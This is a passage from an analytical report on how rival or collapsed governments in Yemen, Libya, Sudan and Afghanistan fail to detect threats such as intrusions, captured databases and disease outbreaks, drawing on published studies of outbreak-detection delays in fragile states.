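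Because the Houthis control the telecommunications ministry in Sanaa, they also have a controlling stake in Yemen Mobile, the largest mobile operator, which has 40 percent of the market according to the Counter Extremism Project. The recognised government therefore depends on the Houthis for much of the information it could get about network traffic in its own territory. The Houthis can record an intrusion there, but they have no obvious reason to report it.

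The Houthis also control .ye, the national internet domain. Recorded Future found that official sites under it had changed to present the Houthi administration as the government. An online campaign petition, *ICANN: Free Yemen's National Domain (.YE) from Militia Control*, calls on ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the world's domain names, to act. According to the petition, the recognised government has had to use .com and .net addresses instead. A foreign engineer who looks up a Yemeni ministry by its official domain may well end up writing to the Houthi administration in Sanaa. Recorded Future also noted vulnerabilities in YemenNet's main name server, which translates site names into network addresses. Only the Houthi-run company can fix them, though users on both sides would benefit.

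In February 2026 Sanaa's air traffic centre used this control to stop a flight from Jeddah from landing at Al-Mokha, an airport the Houthis do not hold, which stranded 152 passengers waiting to board the return flight. The New Arab reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization recognises the Sanaa centre as the regional hub. Identity checks also depend on Sanaa. The two sides issue cards with different number series, yet both use a central database there, and the country has ended up with duplicate records and no unified register.

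### Libya's shared central bank

Libya has a UN-recognised Government of National Unity in Tripoli and a rival administration in the east, backed by the House of Representatives and Khalifa Haftar's Libyan National Army. The split deepened when elections were postponed indefinitely in December 2021, according to allAfrica's *Libya's Political Process Regains Momentum, but Window for Action Is Narrowing* (2026).

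The two sides in Libya spent 2026 negotiating. In June they agreed to share power in what Alec Soltes's *Libya's Elite Pact* (allAfrica, 2026) calls functionally a dual executive. On 30 August they settled a dispute over the elections commission, but the High State Council, a second legislative chamber in Tripoli, refused to back the deal, according to *Under pressure, rivals agree an elite pact for unity* (Africa Confidential, 2026). *Saddam Haftar's bid to clear a path to the presidency* (Africa Intelligence, 2026) reports that by mid-November Haftar's son Saddam was discussing with figures in Tripoli how to divide up the political institutions. On 27 November Saddam said he was ready to help unify the governments but gave no dates, according to *Libya Army Deputy Backs a Unity Framework* (The Rio Times, 2026).

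Libya's central bank split in 2014, when the eastern parliament appointed its own governor. The eastern branch later issued banknotes printed in Russia, and the two halves announced their reunification only in August 2023. A year later, the Presidential Council in Tripoli installed new leaders at the bank. The eastern authorities rejected them and shut down most of the country's oil production. The United Nations brokered a settlement in late September 2024, and Naji Issa became governor in October.

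His departure shows how long a divided state can take to make a single decision. On 9 August 2026 Issa sent his resignation to the heads of both chambers. Xinhua's Arabic service reported that a committee of the House of Representatives and the head of the Presidential Council refused it, while the head of the High State Council told Issa to carry on until the legal procedure was complete. It also reported that the House's leadership provisionally accepted the resignation on 22 October and put a board member, Fawzi Abu Khzam, in charge. The full House confirmed this on 2 November, 85 days after Issa sent the letters, by 78 votes among the 90 members present, according to Xinhua's *Libya's House of Representatives officially appoints new central bank chief* (2026). The Rio Times' *Libya's Central Bank Completes Handover* (2026) dates the handover to 8 November.

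*Libya's Central Bank Governor Submits Resignation* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) reports that Issa confirmed the letters were genuine but called his reasons too sensitive to explain. His reasons may have been personal. But if he had discovered something wrong at the bank, a specific complaint would have given one side something to use against the other, so a vague letter would have been prudent.

Foreign institutions reacted before Libya had settled the succession at its central bank. In early November the US Treasury suspended dollar transactions with the bank after the Federal Reserve raised concerns about the opaque appointment, according to Africa Intelligence's *US Treasury suspends dollar transactions with Libya's central bank* (2026). The two Libyan governments may share a central bank, but it is less useful to both if foreigners are unsure who speaks for it.

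Audit bodies depend on the same rival governments. The Libyan Political Agreement of 2015 requires the two chambers to seek consensus on who leads the central bank, the Audit Bureau and the anti-corruption authority. This requirement can protect an auditor whom one government wants to remove for finding too much, but it can also keep an ineffective auditor in office for years because the chambers cannot agree on a replacement.

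Libya's armed forces remain separate. Tabikha (2026), in *Libya's rival militaries hold landmark unification talks on home soil*, describes a July meeting in Sirte between two chiefs of staff, Khaled Haftar for the east and Salah Al Din Al Namroush for Tripoli. An investigator tracking a weapons shipment across the country would need cooperation from both. Prosecutors seem to have had more success working across the divide, since the forged family records they pursued came from Surman in the west and from Sirte and Sebha, which Haftar's forces hold.

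Hanna Tetteh, the UN envoy to Libya, blamed the power cuts of summer 2026 on fragmented institutions and uncoordinated decisions, according to Xinhua's *UN envoy calls for political will to advance Libya's political process* (2026). She also blamed underinvestment and the diversion of public money, which happen in united countries too. Her job is to promote unification, which may lead her to emphasize the split. Nobody has separated the effect of the split from that of the other causes.

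### What the war in Sudan destroyed

The war in Sudan destroyed many state institutions within weeks, whereas the rival governments in Yemen and Libya are fighting over institutions that still work. Fighting between the army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group, began on 15 April 2023 in Khartoum, where the state kept most of its servers.

Global Voices' *The ongoing conflict's impact on ICT and digital transformation efforts in Sudan* reports that fire destroyed the Ministry of Higher Education's data centre. The RSF took over a telecommunications tower that housed the government's data centre, and the official spokesman's website went offline as a result. By 16 June only 12 percent of websites and services under .sd, the national domain, were working. The state company that processes electronic payments could not operate for more than five months because its technicians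 could not reach the machines. People instead moved money through an improvised online service that had no official oversight.

The state-linked operator Sudani put its losses at more than $70 million. An executive told CGTN in January 2026 that these included the "Tier-4" data centre that hosted government institutions. Tier 4 is the highest grade of protection against equipment failure, but that protection depends on the owner controlling the building.

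Some data survived because it was stored elsewhere. The education authorities had backed up national school exam results to the cloud. The telecommunications regulator's website was on a server in the Netherlands and the justice ministry's was on one in Germany, despite what a former central bank official described as an undeclared policy of keeping government data inside Sudan. Officials who ignored the policy probably preserved more data than those who followed it, although a public website holds far less than a ministry's files.

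The police opened a new website where people could report thefts, sexual violence and other crimes, so the state could again record what was happening. But the replacement sites were outside the .sd domain, so citizens could not tell from the address whether a site was official. The digital rights group SMEX describes a case of impersonation in which a Twitter account issued statements in the name of Sudan's intelligence service until the service disowned it.

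On 2 February 2024 all three of Sudan's main mobile networks went down. A telecommunications executive told Khalil (2025), who studied the sector for SMEX, that RSF men had gone to the companies' headquarters and forced them to switch off. Khalil's study gives the number affected as both more than 14 million users and nearly 30 million people, and the length of the outage as both nearly ten days and more than a month. The lengths may differ partly because service returned to some regions first. Zain, the largest operator, restored its network on 3 March from new data centres in Port Sudan, on the Red Sea coast, and Sudani's parent company then restored service in stages. Port Sudan now handles most of the country's international traffic, and engineers there told CGTN that a long failure could cut off entire regions.

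Western Sudan gained much less from the move. Madibu reports in *Three years of blackouts in western Sudan* that most of Darfur and Kordofan have had no regular coverage since July 2023. Looters took copper cables, generators and solar panels, some of which ended up in Chad and the Central African Republic. People in the city of Nyala sent letters to relatives through the bus company. Messages that had taken seconds, including any reports of something unusual, now took as long as a bus journey through a war zone.

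Satellite internet partly reconnected the region from late 2023. A journalist in the city of Ed Daein found a shop selling Starlink access for about $1 an hour, and a merchant there told Madibu that trade with Chad and South Sudan continued almost normally. But users have to speak in front of whoever else is in the shop, which might deter them from reporting on the local armed group even if it doesn't stop them from ordering sugar.

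The RSF and its allies declared a rival government in 2025, with Nyala as its seat. An economist quoted by CGTN says the army-backed government has resumed work in Khartoum. Phone companies have to deal with both. A Zain employee told Madibu that the RSF authorities in West Darfur had recently ordered a complete shutdown, and that the company could restore service the same day if the authorities agreed. The national regulator has the legal power to license networks, but a major general led it when the war began, so the RSF has no reason to regard it as neutral.

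### Why some shared institutions survive

| Country | Duplicated | Still shared | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | Governments, central banks, series of identity numbers | Main network, .ye domain, airspace control and civil database, all run from Sanaa | A common currency value; reportedly about 40% of telecommunications coverage |
| Libya | Governments, legislative chambers, army commands | Central bank, elections commission and, it seems, prosecutors | An agreed way to settle who holds office |
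| Sudan | Governments, since 2025 | Commercial phone companies, where both sides let them work | Government data centres; regular phone coverage in most of Darfur and Kordofan |

A country's internet domain and the centre that manages its airspace are hard for a rival government to duplicate because the rest of the world accepts only one of each. Al-Baheth explains that bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union treat a state as a single legal entity and work with whoever keeps the equipment running, which he distinguishes from political recognition. This approach makes sense for safety, since two centres giving orders to the same aircraft would be worse than one hostile centre, but it also gives an advantage to whichever side captures the building first.

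Money helps to explain the rest. Both Libyan camps depend on the central bank to turn oil revenue into salaries, so both lose if it stops working. In Sudan, about 40 percent of telecommunications revenue went to the finance ministry in taxes, according to Ammar Qasim Hamouda, a telecommunications expert whom Madibu interviewed. He thinks both sides may cut service to deny each other the income, even in areas they control. In Yemen, telecommunications reportedly earns the Houthis over $1 billion a year, some of it from customers in government territory. The government would gain by cutting off that income, but it has no adequate replacement for the network it would lose. These cases suggest that a shared institution is safest when both sides profit from it, though Libya's 2024 crisis shows that they may still fight over who runs it.

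### Whether two authorities notice more than one

Two rival governments might notice more threats than a single complacent one, but this depends almost entirely on whether they talk to each other. In Beirut, a single government failed to act on many warnings about the port, and a rival with its own inspectors could have embarrassed it into acting.

Suppose a united state would notice 60 percent of threats. After a split, each half has fewer staff and notices 40 percent, independently of the other. Assume, generously, that both can observe the whole country. At least one of them then notices 1 − 0.6² = 64 percent of threats, slightly more than the united state did. But only the government that controls the place can act there, and it notices 40 percent by itself. In the other 24 percent of cases only its rival knows. If h is the chance that the rival passes the warning on and the other side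 believes it, then

share that reaches the right government = 0.40 + 0.24h

The divided country does better than the united one only if h is above five in six. If the two authorities never share anything, the second adds nothing. The numbers are invented, but whatever the numbers, a second observer helps only through warnings that are passed across the front line.

Rivals publicise each other's failures. The Sudanese army announced that the RSF had occupied a data centre belonging to Sudani's parent company on 23 April 2023, and an independent project that measures internet outages recorded the loss of service that day and its return the next. Such scrutiny works when the accusation harms an enemy and a third party can check it. The blackout of February 2024 was harder to judge, because measurements from abroad rarely show who ordered a shutdown. Each side publicly blamed the other, and Hamouda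 cites an unconfirmed analysis, attributed to official sources, that the army had ordered the cuts in RSF areas.

Rivalry gives each side a reason to hide bad news about itself. If YemenNet admitted that intruders had got into its systems, it would strengthen the case for AdenNet and risk losing revenue. A local official also has more to fear from reporting a weakness when an enemy 60 kilometres away could exploit it. Outsiders therefore cannot take either government's silence as a sign that nothing has happened.

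The UN mission in Libya has tried to get around this by bringing the two chambers together with the Tripoli government and Haftar's command, rather than negotiating with each chamber separately, as Tetteh explains in allAfrica's *UN Hails Libya Election Deal* (2026). The resulting agreement reconstitutes the board of the elections commission so that all three of the country's regions have representatives who can watch each other. Someone with a warning could copy the method by sending both governments the same text at the same time and telling each that the other has it. Neither could then suppress the warning unnoticed, and whichever ignored it would risk the blame. This would suit a warning about a contaminated shipment or an approaching epidemic, but it would be a mistake for the hospital server in Aden, because an enemy would learn from the warning where to break in.

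## The fall of Afghanistan's security services and the capture of their databases

When one side wins a war outright, the country avoids having rival governments, but the winner also gets the loser's records. In August 2021 the Taliban captured 33 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in ten days. They also took at least some of the data that the old government and its American backers had collected to find insurgents. Those records included the names of the government's own soldiers, police, intelligence officers and judges.

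### The ten days

The fullest official account of the collapse is SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023). SIGAR was the US inspector general for Afghan reconstruction. In February 2020 the United States agreed with the Taliban to withdraw all its troops and contractors. In May 2021 at least 200 soldiers surrendered at six bases in Baghlan province, and 26 other posts gave up after private talks with the Taliban. Provincial capitals began to fall on 6 August. By the time President Ashraf Ghani fled on 15 August, six of the seven army corps had surrendered or dissolved. The last fought on for two more days.

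The intelligence service, the National Directorate of Security, disappeared too. Some of its special operatives were among the more than 30,000 evacuees with reported links to the CIA. The airlift may have saved their lives, but it took much of their experience out of the country.

The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) lists six immediate causes and eight older ones for the collapse of the Afghan security forces, and puts the American withdrawal first. US forces carried out 7,423 airstrikes in 2019, then cut back sharply. The contractors who maintained Afghan aircraft left from May 2021. American troops had also gathered intelligence for Afghan units that were supposed to be learning to gather it themselves. President Ashraf Ghani kept replacing commanders with loyalists. On 1 August he was still presenting a plan to turn the war around within six months.

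SIGAR's Gene Aloise later told reporters that corruption was perhaps the largest factor in the failure of the whole American effort, according to Defense One (2025). Corruption and the withdrawal can both explain the collapse, since corruption could have weakened the forces years before the withdrawal exposed the damage. SIGAR had limited evidence for either explanation. The Pentagon and the State Department denied it access to their staff, and it interviewed nobody from the Taliban.

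### Soldiers who existed only on the payroll

Ghost soldiers are names on a payroll whose wages somebody else collects. They cost more than $300 million a year, according to The News International's *US says $300m per year lost to ‘ghost soldiers’ in Afghanistan*, which cites SIGAR. To stop the theft, the Pentagon hired an Afghan company, Netlinks, in March 2016 to build the Afghan Personnel and Pay System (APPS), at a cost that SIGAR puts at $64.8 million. In the last weeks of the war, APPS gave these figures for the police:

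| Date in 2021 | Police listed | Reported present | Implied number on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 111,850 | 96.5% | about 107,900 |
| 29 July | 112,431 | 94.2% | about 105,900 |
| 14 August | 112,924 | 93.5% | about 105,600 |

The Taliban held roughly half the country's districts by 29 July and nearly all of it by 14 August, yet the reported number of police on duty fell by only 2 percent. John Sopko, who led SIGAR, called the system "total farce and total fiction" in an interview carried by KUNR radio (2021). The Biden administration spoke of about 300,000 soldiers and police, but Khalid Payenda, a former Afghan finance minister, estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 troops were available.

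APPS was supposed to check each employee against a biometric record, such as fingerprints or an iris scan. SIGAR found that APPS had no working electronic link to the biometric system, so staff compared records by hand, and 7,100 duplicate identity numbers got through. Pentagon officials said APPS gave the first sign, after mid-May, that more men were deserting. But it badly understated the increase, and officials who pocketed the wages of ghost personnel had an incentive to keep reporting them present.

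### The databases left behind

Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans* (March 2022) covers six systems. The Guardian's *The Taliban are showing us the dangers of personal data* adds the voter registration databases. Context's *A year on, Afghans hide out fearing death by data* shows an election official scanning a voter's finger in 2018.

| System | What it held | Who built, ran or funded it | Taliban access |
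|---|---|---|---|
| US military biometric system and its handheld scanners | Fingerprints, irises and faces of at least 2.5 million people in Afghanistan | Pentagon, from 2004, with Northrop Grumman and later Leidos | Some scanners seized; no evidence of access to the central database |
| Afghan police and army biometric system (AABIS) | Biometrics of soldiers and police, for checks against prisoners' records | Afghan government with FBI support, from 2009 | Disputed |
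| Army and police payroll (APPS) | Careers, addresses, relatives and two character witnesses for each person | Netlinks, with Pentagon money | Disputed |
| Intelligence service payroll | Similar details about its staff | The service itself, which the US funded | Reported but unverified |
| Supreme Court payroll | Judges' biometrics, addresses, families and cars | The EU may have helped fund it | Judges believe so; unverified |
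| Electronic identity cards (e-Tazkira) | Biometrics, relatives, ethnicity, religion and profession | Grand Technology Resources, with US, EU and World Bank money | Under Taliban control |
| Voter records | Registrations | Afghan election authorities | Reportedly under Taliban control |

The Pentagon had supplied 1,244 biometric identification systems to Afghan forces and told Congress that nearly all such equipment stayed in the country. Biometric Update's *Greater threats identified for Afghanistan’s highly detailed biometric databases* reports that the captured scanners gave only limited access to data, because most of it was on secure servers elsewhere. But two American soldiers told Human Rights Watch that a scanner could store several thousand profiles, including which US agency each person had worked for. Even one scanner could therefore endanger people in a district.

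Accounts conflict over whether the Taliban gained access to APPS, the payroll system. A former government adviser told Human Rights Watch that ministry staff lost access to it a week before Kabul fell and believed the United States had removed the servers. A former official told a journalist that the Taliban had access. SIGAR could not establish whether anyone had wiped the networks that stored biometric data. SIGAR closed on 31 January 2026 (SIGAR, 2026).

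### The British leak and the dispute over what the Taliban already had

A separate leak made it important in Britain to know what data the Taliban held. In February 2022 an unauthorised disclosure from the Ministry of Defence exposed 33,000 lines of data about some 18,800 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, and about their families. The ministry found out only in August 2023, and a court order then kept the leak secret for almost two years.

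In *The Independent Policy Review*, Rimmer (2025), a retired civil servant with an intelligence background, advised the government that the leaked list was unlikely to add much to what the Taliban knew. Rimmer reported that the Taliban had obtained the army and police payroll and were thought to have obtained all the old government's biometric records. The judgment that lifted the secrecy order (UK Judiciary, 2025) relays Rimmer's conclusion.

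An anonymous volunteer who helps Afghans with their applications gave a nearly opposite account in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Afghan Data Breach and Resettlement Schemes* (2025). She said that the main biometric database went down as Kabul fell and that someone deleted the payroll remotely about three weeks later, but that the results of lie-detector tests survived on another server. By her account, the Taliban needed two years to piece together what remained, which would make the British list far more valuable to them.

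Neither witness had inspected the servers. Rimmer acknowledges relying on often anecdotal evidence and takes much of the detail about the two databases from an August 2021 magazine article. The volunteer does not explain how she knows about the deletions. SIGAR reports that the Pentagon had an APPS count for 14 August, so the data probably still existed somewhere that day, though it may no longer have been in Kabul.

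According to AfghanEvac, a group that follows Afghan resettlement, the House of Commons Defence Committee declined in its July report, *Shifting heaven and earth?* (2026), to treat Rimmer's review as conclusive on risk, and left open whether the Taliban had used the list. In June 2026, about 3,700 of the people eligible for relocation were thought to still be in Afghanistan. In August, *Personal Data of Afghan Allies to Britain Leaked for 50th Time* (Rahmati, 2026) reported another leak.

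### What links the records to reprisals

The Taliban had used biometrics against their enemies before they captured any ministry. In 2016 and 2017 journalists reported that fighters had stopped buses, scanned the passengers and killed those they identified as members of the security forces. Privacy International's *Afghanistan* notes that the source of the fighters' data is unclear.

After the takeover, the Taliban announced an amnesty for former officials, but killings continued. Human Rights Watch documented 47 former members of the security forces whom the Taliban killed or forcibly disappeared between 15 August and 31 October 2021. Rimmer puts the figure from the same investigation at over 100, and says it found that the Taliban used employment records to identify people. The UN mission recorded 160 extrajudicial killings in the first ten months, and 800 violations of all kinds against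 former officials and forces by June 2023. The Afghan rights group Rawadari counted 83 killings of former government employees and their relatives in 2023 and 91 in 2024. The British volunteer's network says it has documented more than 300, but does not say over what period.

None of these totals measures how many people were killed because they were identified through a database. Neighbours often knew who had served in the army, the Taliban searched captured phones for contacts, and some killings settled private feuds. Restrictions on reporting make it even harder to establish why someone was killed.

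Individual cases are better evidence about particular records. One judge fled her home before the Taliban arrived. They then went to her mother's house, an address that she said appeared only in the Supreme Court's system. According to messages among Afghan judges, officials at a passport office in Bamiyan identified a judge partly by his fingerprints and arrested him.

Another case suggests a gap in the Taliban's access. They held a former military commander for 12 days in November 2021, scanned his irises and fingerprints with an American device, and said they would kill him if it showed he had been in the military. The device found no match. He had taken part in US military training, and American forces were encouraged to enrol the biometrics of everyone who did, so his record probably existed somewhere the device could not reach. This is only one case, from three months after the takeover.

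### Why capturing a detection system counts twice

A government that wants to keep insurgents out of its police has to record everyone who joins. The Afghan Automated Biometric Identification System (AABIS) held the fingerprints of soldiers and police so that staff could compare them with prisoners' records. Anyone who captures such a system can use it to check whether a man stopped at a checkpoint used to be a policeman. The old service loses its means of finding infiltrators, and the new rulers can identify the people who did that work.

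The captured intelligence files endanger possible informants as well as staff. Rimmer reports that the Taliban obtained information about both groups when they took over the intelligence service. Anyone who learns of this has a good reason not to inform for the next government.

Ghost soldiers, the invented names on the payroll, did little to protect real soldiers from being identified through captured records. Suppose a payroll lists 300,000 names and only 50,000 belong to serving soldiers. It overstates the size of the army sixfold, but someone checking a prisoner can still look up that prisoner's entry.

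People who fear that a government database will be captured may also hide facts about themselves when they register. A deputy commander in the armed forces registered for his e-Tazkira as a farmer, and five judges told Human Rights Watch that they had concealed their profession. Their caution was sensible, but it made the register less accurate while the old government was still using it.

Intelligence agencies also lost human sources. The British volunteer says Afghans sent her reports of Taliban troop movements and militant training camps because their British and American handlers had dropped them after the airlift. Some of the reports may have been wrong, but she had nobody to pass them to, so they never reached people who could have checked them.

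### Destroying or moving records in time

Afghan units burned documents and smashed computers as the Taliban approached. This probably protected some operational plans, but it could not hide who had served, because other institutions had copies of that information. Rimmer names the ministries' payroll and pension files, the biometric centre, the military hospitals, and Kabul Bank, which paid the wages.

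Backups that protect records from fire also make them harder for their owner to erase. As an illustration, if five institutions hold a soldier's details and each independently has a 90 percent chance of destroying them in time, the chance that all five succeed is only 59 percent (0.9⁵).

The army and police payroll may have escaped capture. According to ministry staff, the Americans took the servers out of the country before Kabul fell, while a friendly government still held the ministries. The volunteer's account is that someone deleted the records remotely after the city fell, which would not have required entering a ministry. The lie-detector files apparently survived because they were on a different server. Data on scanners with their own storage was even harder to protect, because someone would have had to recover or wipe each scanner.

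Deciding when to delete data is also difficult. Deleting a payroll early stops soldiers' wages and shows them that their government expects to lose. Waiting is risky when three provinces are falling a day. Erasing the identity register would have left millions of civilians without proof of identity. A government can move copies abroad beforehand, as Ukraine did, or collect less data to begin with. *RAND warns security biometrics, digital ID can become tools for targeting* (Kimery, 2026) reports a recommendation that security agencies be required to justify their need for such technology before acquiring it.

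### What the Taliban can see

Surveillance continued in Afghanistan after the collapse. Rimmer judged in 2025 that the Taliban had effective control of the whole country, which the old government lacked in its last years. Violence had fallen since the war. Afghans resettled in Britain reported many more house searches in Kabul, and the British volunteer says the Taliban inherited equipment that can trace a phone to within metres.

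The Taliban have also kept civilian systems running and added new ones. Afghanistan has issued 18.3 million e-Tazkira identity cards (McConvey, 2026, *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers*), though this total includes cards from before the takeover. The news site Afghan Paper reported that the interior ministry announced its first rapid DNA identification system in July 2026. The only evidence of how well the system works comes from the ministry itself.

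The Taliban state may be better at finding its opponents than the government it replaced, but foreign governments worry about different people, such as members of al-Qaeda. *UN Report Finds Al-Qaeda and Other Militant Groups Afghanistan* (Rahmati, 2026) describes a UN finding that 250 members of the Turkistan Islamic Party, a militant group, have joined the Taliban police and that al-Qaeda leaders remain in Kabul. The police may know exactly where these men are and see no reason to report or arrest them, much as the country's financial intelligence unit could hardly freeze its own superiors' assets.

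Dangers that are new to everyone are harder to detect and stop, because house searches and checkpoints do little against an unfamiliar illness or a computer intrusion. The Taliban have also crushed the independent press, which might have reported either one, and their ban on girls' education reduces the number of future doctors and technicians.

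## How late disease outbreaks are detected in conflict zones

Researchers have measured how late disease outbreaks are detected in many weak states. The delay is the time between the start of a fever, which a patient or relative can usually date, and when the health ministry hears of it. Nobody seems to have made similar measurements for computer intrusions or smuggled cargo in countries at war, so the outbreak figures are the best available guide to how late a damaged state learns of a new threat, though many of the dates are missing or estimated.

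### Counting known diseases and collecting rumours

Indicator-based surveillance is the regular counting of known conditions to spot unusual rises. Before the war, health workers in Sudan reported 26 listed diseases immediately or weekly (Khogali, AbuKoura and colleagues, 2025, *SWOT Analysis of Communicable Disease Surveillance in Sudan*). Event-based surveillance collects reports and rumours of anything unusual, including events that don't fit an existing category. A nurse might report several unexplained deaths in one village, or a herder might report a field of dead cattle. A new disease can also appear in indicator-based data as a rise in an existing category such as fever, but only event-based surveillance is designed to find new diseases.

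Sudan used both methods, but different directorates ran different parts of the system, and the system's budget had been shrinking for years. Some of the weakness predates the crisis, as it did in Beirut's port.

In 2021, public health specialists proposed a common standard called the 7-1-7 target. Under it, a country has seven days to detect an outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify public health authorities, and seven days to complete the first response measures, such as investigating, testing samples and isolating patients.

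### Estimates from 5 to 29 days

Bruckner and Checchi (2011), in *Detection of infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*, reviewed published reports on 38 outbreaks in fragile states, countries whose institutions are too weak to manage the risks they face. They could calculate the time from onset to detection for only 16 outbreaks, where the median was 29 days and the range was 7 to 80 days. Investigators typically arrived a week after detection. Where vaccination was the main remedy, it began a median of 55 days after detection.

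Analysis of routine data detected 10 of the 35 outbreaks for which the source of the alarm was known, and health workers in a surveillance system reported another 10. The remaining 15 were detected through informal reports. A United Nations radio operator reported malaria in the Afghan province of Bamian, and the Korean embassy in Myanmar reported a parasite among Koreans in Yangon. In Chad, a visiting vaccination officer from the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières noticed a measles outbreak in clinic figures that nobody was analysing.

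Informal reports seem to have been the slowest. Among the individual outbreaks for which Bruckner and Checchi list delays, the median was 11 days for the three found by data analysis, 30 days for the five that health workers reported formally, and 46 days for the five found informally. These samples are tiny, and informal reports may look slow because they came from places with no better way to detect outbreaks. In Bosobolo, a rebel-held district of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, influenza spread for 80 days before a local aid group reported it, and without that group the outbreak might never have entered the data.

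Ratnayake, Finger and colleagues (2020) found a much shorter delay in *Early detection of cholera epidemics to support control in fragile states*. Across 76 cholera outbreaks, the median time was 5 days to detection and 10 days to the first response. But 51 of the outbreaks had no recorded date for the first patient's symptoms. For these, the researchers assumed that symptoms began five days before the patient reached a clinic, the median for the other outbreaks. Clinics usually raised the alarm on the day the patient arrived, so the five-day result depends mainly on the 25 outbreaks with a recorded date.

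The third estimate comes from *Measuring Timeliness of Outbreak Response in the World Health Organization African Region* (Impouma, Roelens and colleagues, 2020), which covers the 47 member countries of the World Health Organization (WHO) African region. Usable dates were available for 184 of 296 outbreaks. The median delay was 8 days, so at least half of these outbreaks would have missed the seven-day target. For a quarter of them, the delay was 28 days or more.

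| Study | Outbreaks with a delay | Countries and period | Median delay | What counts as detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruckner and Checchi | 16, various diseases | Fragile states, 2000–2010 | 29 days | A report goes to the highest appropriate authority |
| Ratnayake and colleagues | 76, all cholera | Mostly fragile states and their neighbours, 2008–2019 | 5 days | A clinic, laboratory, local office or resident raises an alert |
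| Impouma and colleagues | 184, various diseases | WHO African region, 2017–2019 | 8 days | National authorities receive an alert |

### Why the three medians cannot be compared

The table does not show that weak states now detect outbreaks several times faster than they did in the 2000s. An alert from a village clinic comes earlier than a report to a minister about the same outbreak. The African region also includes stable countries such as Botswana and leaves out Sudan, Yemen and Syria.

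The choice of disease matters even more. Impouma and colleagues found a median detection time of 2 days for diseases spread by food or water and 28 days for those that vaccines prevent, partly because one confirmed case of cholera counts as an outbreak, while a measles outbreak requires several cases. *Exploring the burden of cholera in the WHO African region* (Koua, Moussana and colleagues, 2025) also reports a median of 2 days to detect cholera, but 92 to control it.

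A country's median detection time can change with the mix of diseases, even if its surveillance stays the same. Suppose a country always detects cholera in 2 days and measles in 28. In a year with three cholera outbreaks and two measles outbreaks, its median is 2 days. If it has two cholera outbreaks and three measles outbreaks the next year, its median rises to 28 days.

Some of the improvement is probably real. In the African region, the median detection delay fell from 14 days in 2017 to 4 in 2019, and the trend remained after Impouma and colleagues adjusted for the type of disease. But the study ended in December 2019, so it would have missed an outbreak that began that November and was detected in February. This cutoff excludes long delays from the final year in particular. The share of outbreaks with usable dates also fell, from 73 to 54 percent.

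None of the three studies isolates the effect of war. The median delay was 17 days in African countries where a larger share of the population had fled their homes and 7 days in the others, but this difference disappeared after adjustment for type of disease, part of Africa and other factors.

### Fast alerts and slow responses in Syria, Yemen and Darfur

Health workers can sometimes raise an alarm quickly during a war. Ratnayake and colleagues report that in Aleppo in 2015, a rapid test suggested a patient had cholera, someone telephoned the early warning network, and an investigation followed within two days. The fighting made it impossible to confirm the result by growing the bacteria in a laboratory.

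In Yemen in 2011, by contrast, 84 days passed between the first patient's symptoms and the response to a cholera outbreak. No outbreak in the study took more than 29 days to detect, so at least 55 of those days came after detection. Darfur has had the same problem more recently. *Between bullets and outbreaks* (Adam, Badri and colleagues, 2026) reports that response teams there could not verify or contain several suspected cholera outbreaks because they waited months for permission to travel. Sudan's two rival authorities each require permits, and their demands often conflict.

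Peacetime routines can cause delays too. Benin had two rural cholera outbreaks in 2016. Health workers reported one by telephone, and the authorities learned of it 5 days after the first symptoms. For the other, staff waited until the day they normally sent their weekly figures, and detection took 13 days. Across the whole study, responses were about 39 percent faster when the news came as an immediate alert rather than in weekly data.

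Ratnayake and colleagues used a deliberately simple model to estimate how such delays affect the growth of an outbreak. If a cholera outbreak started with three cases and the response came after 10 days, fewer than one in ten simulated outbreaks reached 20 cases, which the study treated as hard to contain. With a response after 30 days, about a third did. But when ten people were ill at the start, nearly all the outbreaks reached 20 cases within 10 days. A state that meets the seven-day target may therefore still respond too late if ten people are already ill when it notices its first patient.

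### The empty category in Darfur

After the war began in April 2023, routine disease reporting collapsed across much of Darfur, and for over a year the health ministry had no reliable data from the region. In 2024 the ministry and WHO started a pilot in East and Central Darfur, where most phone networks were down. Health workers used their own phones and an app that can record cases without a connection and send them later.

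*Evaluation of the early warning alert and response system mobile pilot* (Shimizu, Raja and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 August 2024 to 24 January 2025. During that period, 148 health facilities reported 52,934 cases of ten conditions, half of them confirmed malaria. In January the facilities submitted 59 percent of the weekly reports due. The share of reports arriving on time was 33 percent in the best week and 2 percent in the first week of the year. The 59 percent covers only facilities that had joined the pilot and does not account for other facilities or people who could not reach a clinic.

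The app also had a category for unusual events. An earlier paper on the same pilot, *Piloting a mobile early warning alert and response system* (Shimizu, Raja and colleagues, 2025), gives unexplained deaths, chemical spills and animal die-offs as examples. Nobody reported any such events during the evaluation. Nobody interviewed local people to check whether the clinics had missed something, so nobody could tell whether nothing unusual had happened or the reporting had failed.

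If three unusual events occurred and clinics had a one-in-five chance of reporting each, the chance that the ministry would hear of none would be 0.8³, or 51 percent. If clinics had a four-in-five chance of reporting each, it would be less than 1 percent. A lack of reports is good evidence that nothing happened only when the reporting rate is known to be high, and in Darfur nobody knew the rate.

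According to the evaluation, the system nevertheless helped confirm that there were no suspected cases of cholera or mpox between September and December 2024. That seems too generous, because as of December only five of the 17 known health organisations in the two states were taking part, and two of those had dropped out soon after their first reports. Some local outbreaks may have gone undetected, according to the 2025 paper itself.

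The pilot still achieved a lot with no budget for equipment, phone credit or payments to staff. It raised alerts about suspected measles and about sudden paralysis, a possible sign of polio. Its weekly form had 14 fields, against 265 in the national system, which helps explain why overworked clinics were willing to fill it in. The health ministry later extended it to all of Darfur, where it reached 572 facilities. But the service counted 26,662 confirmed malaria cases and no unusual events, which is at least consistent with the expectation that weakened states keep counting familiar dangers after they have stopped finding unfamiliar ones.

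### Ebola in eastern Congo in 2026

On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in Ituri, a north-eastern province with an ongoing armed conflict. By 2 December it had caused 12,550 confirmed cases, 6,209 of them fatal, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). There is no approved vaccine for Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the Zaire virus that causes most Ebola outbreaks.

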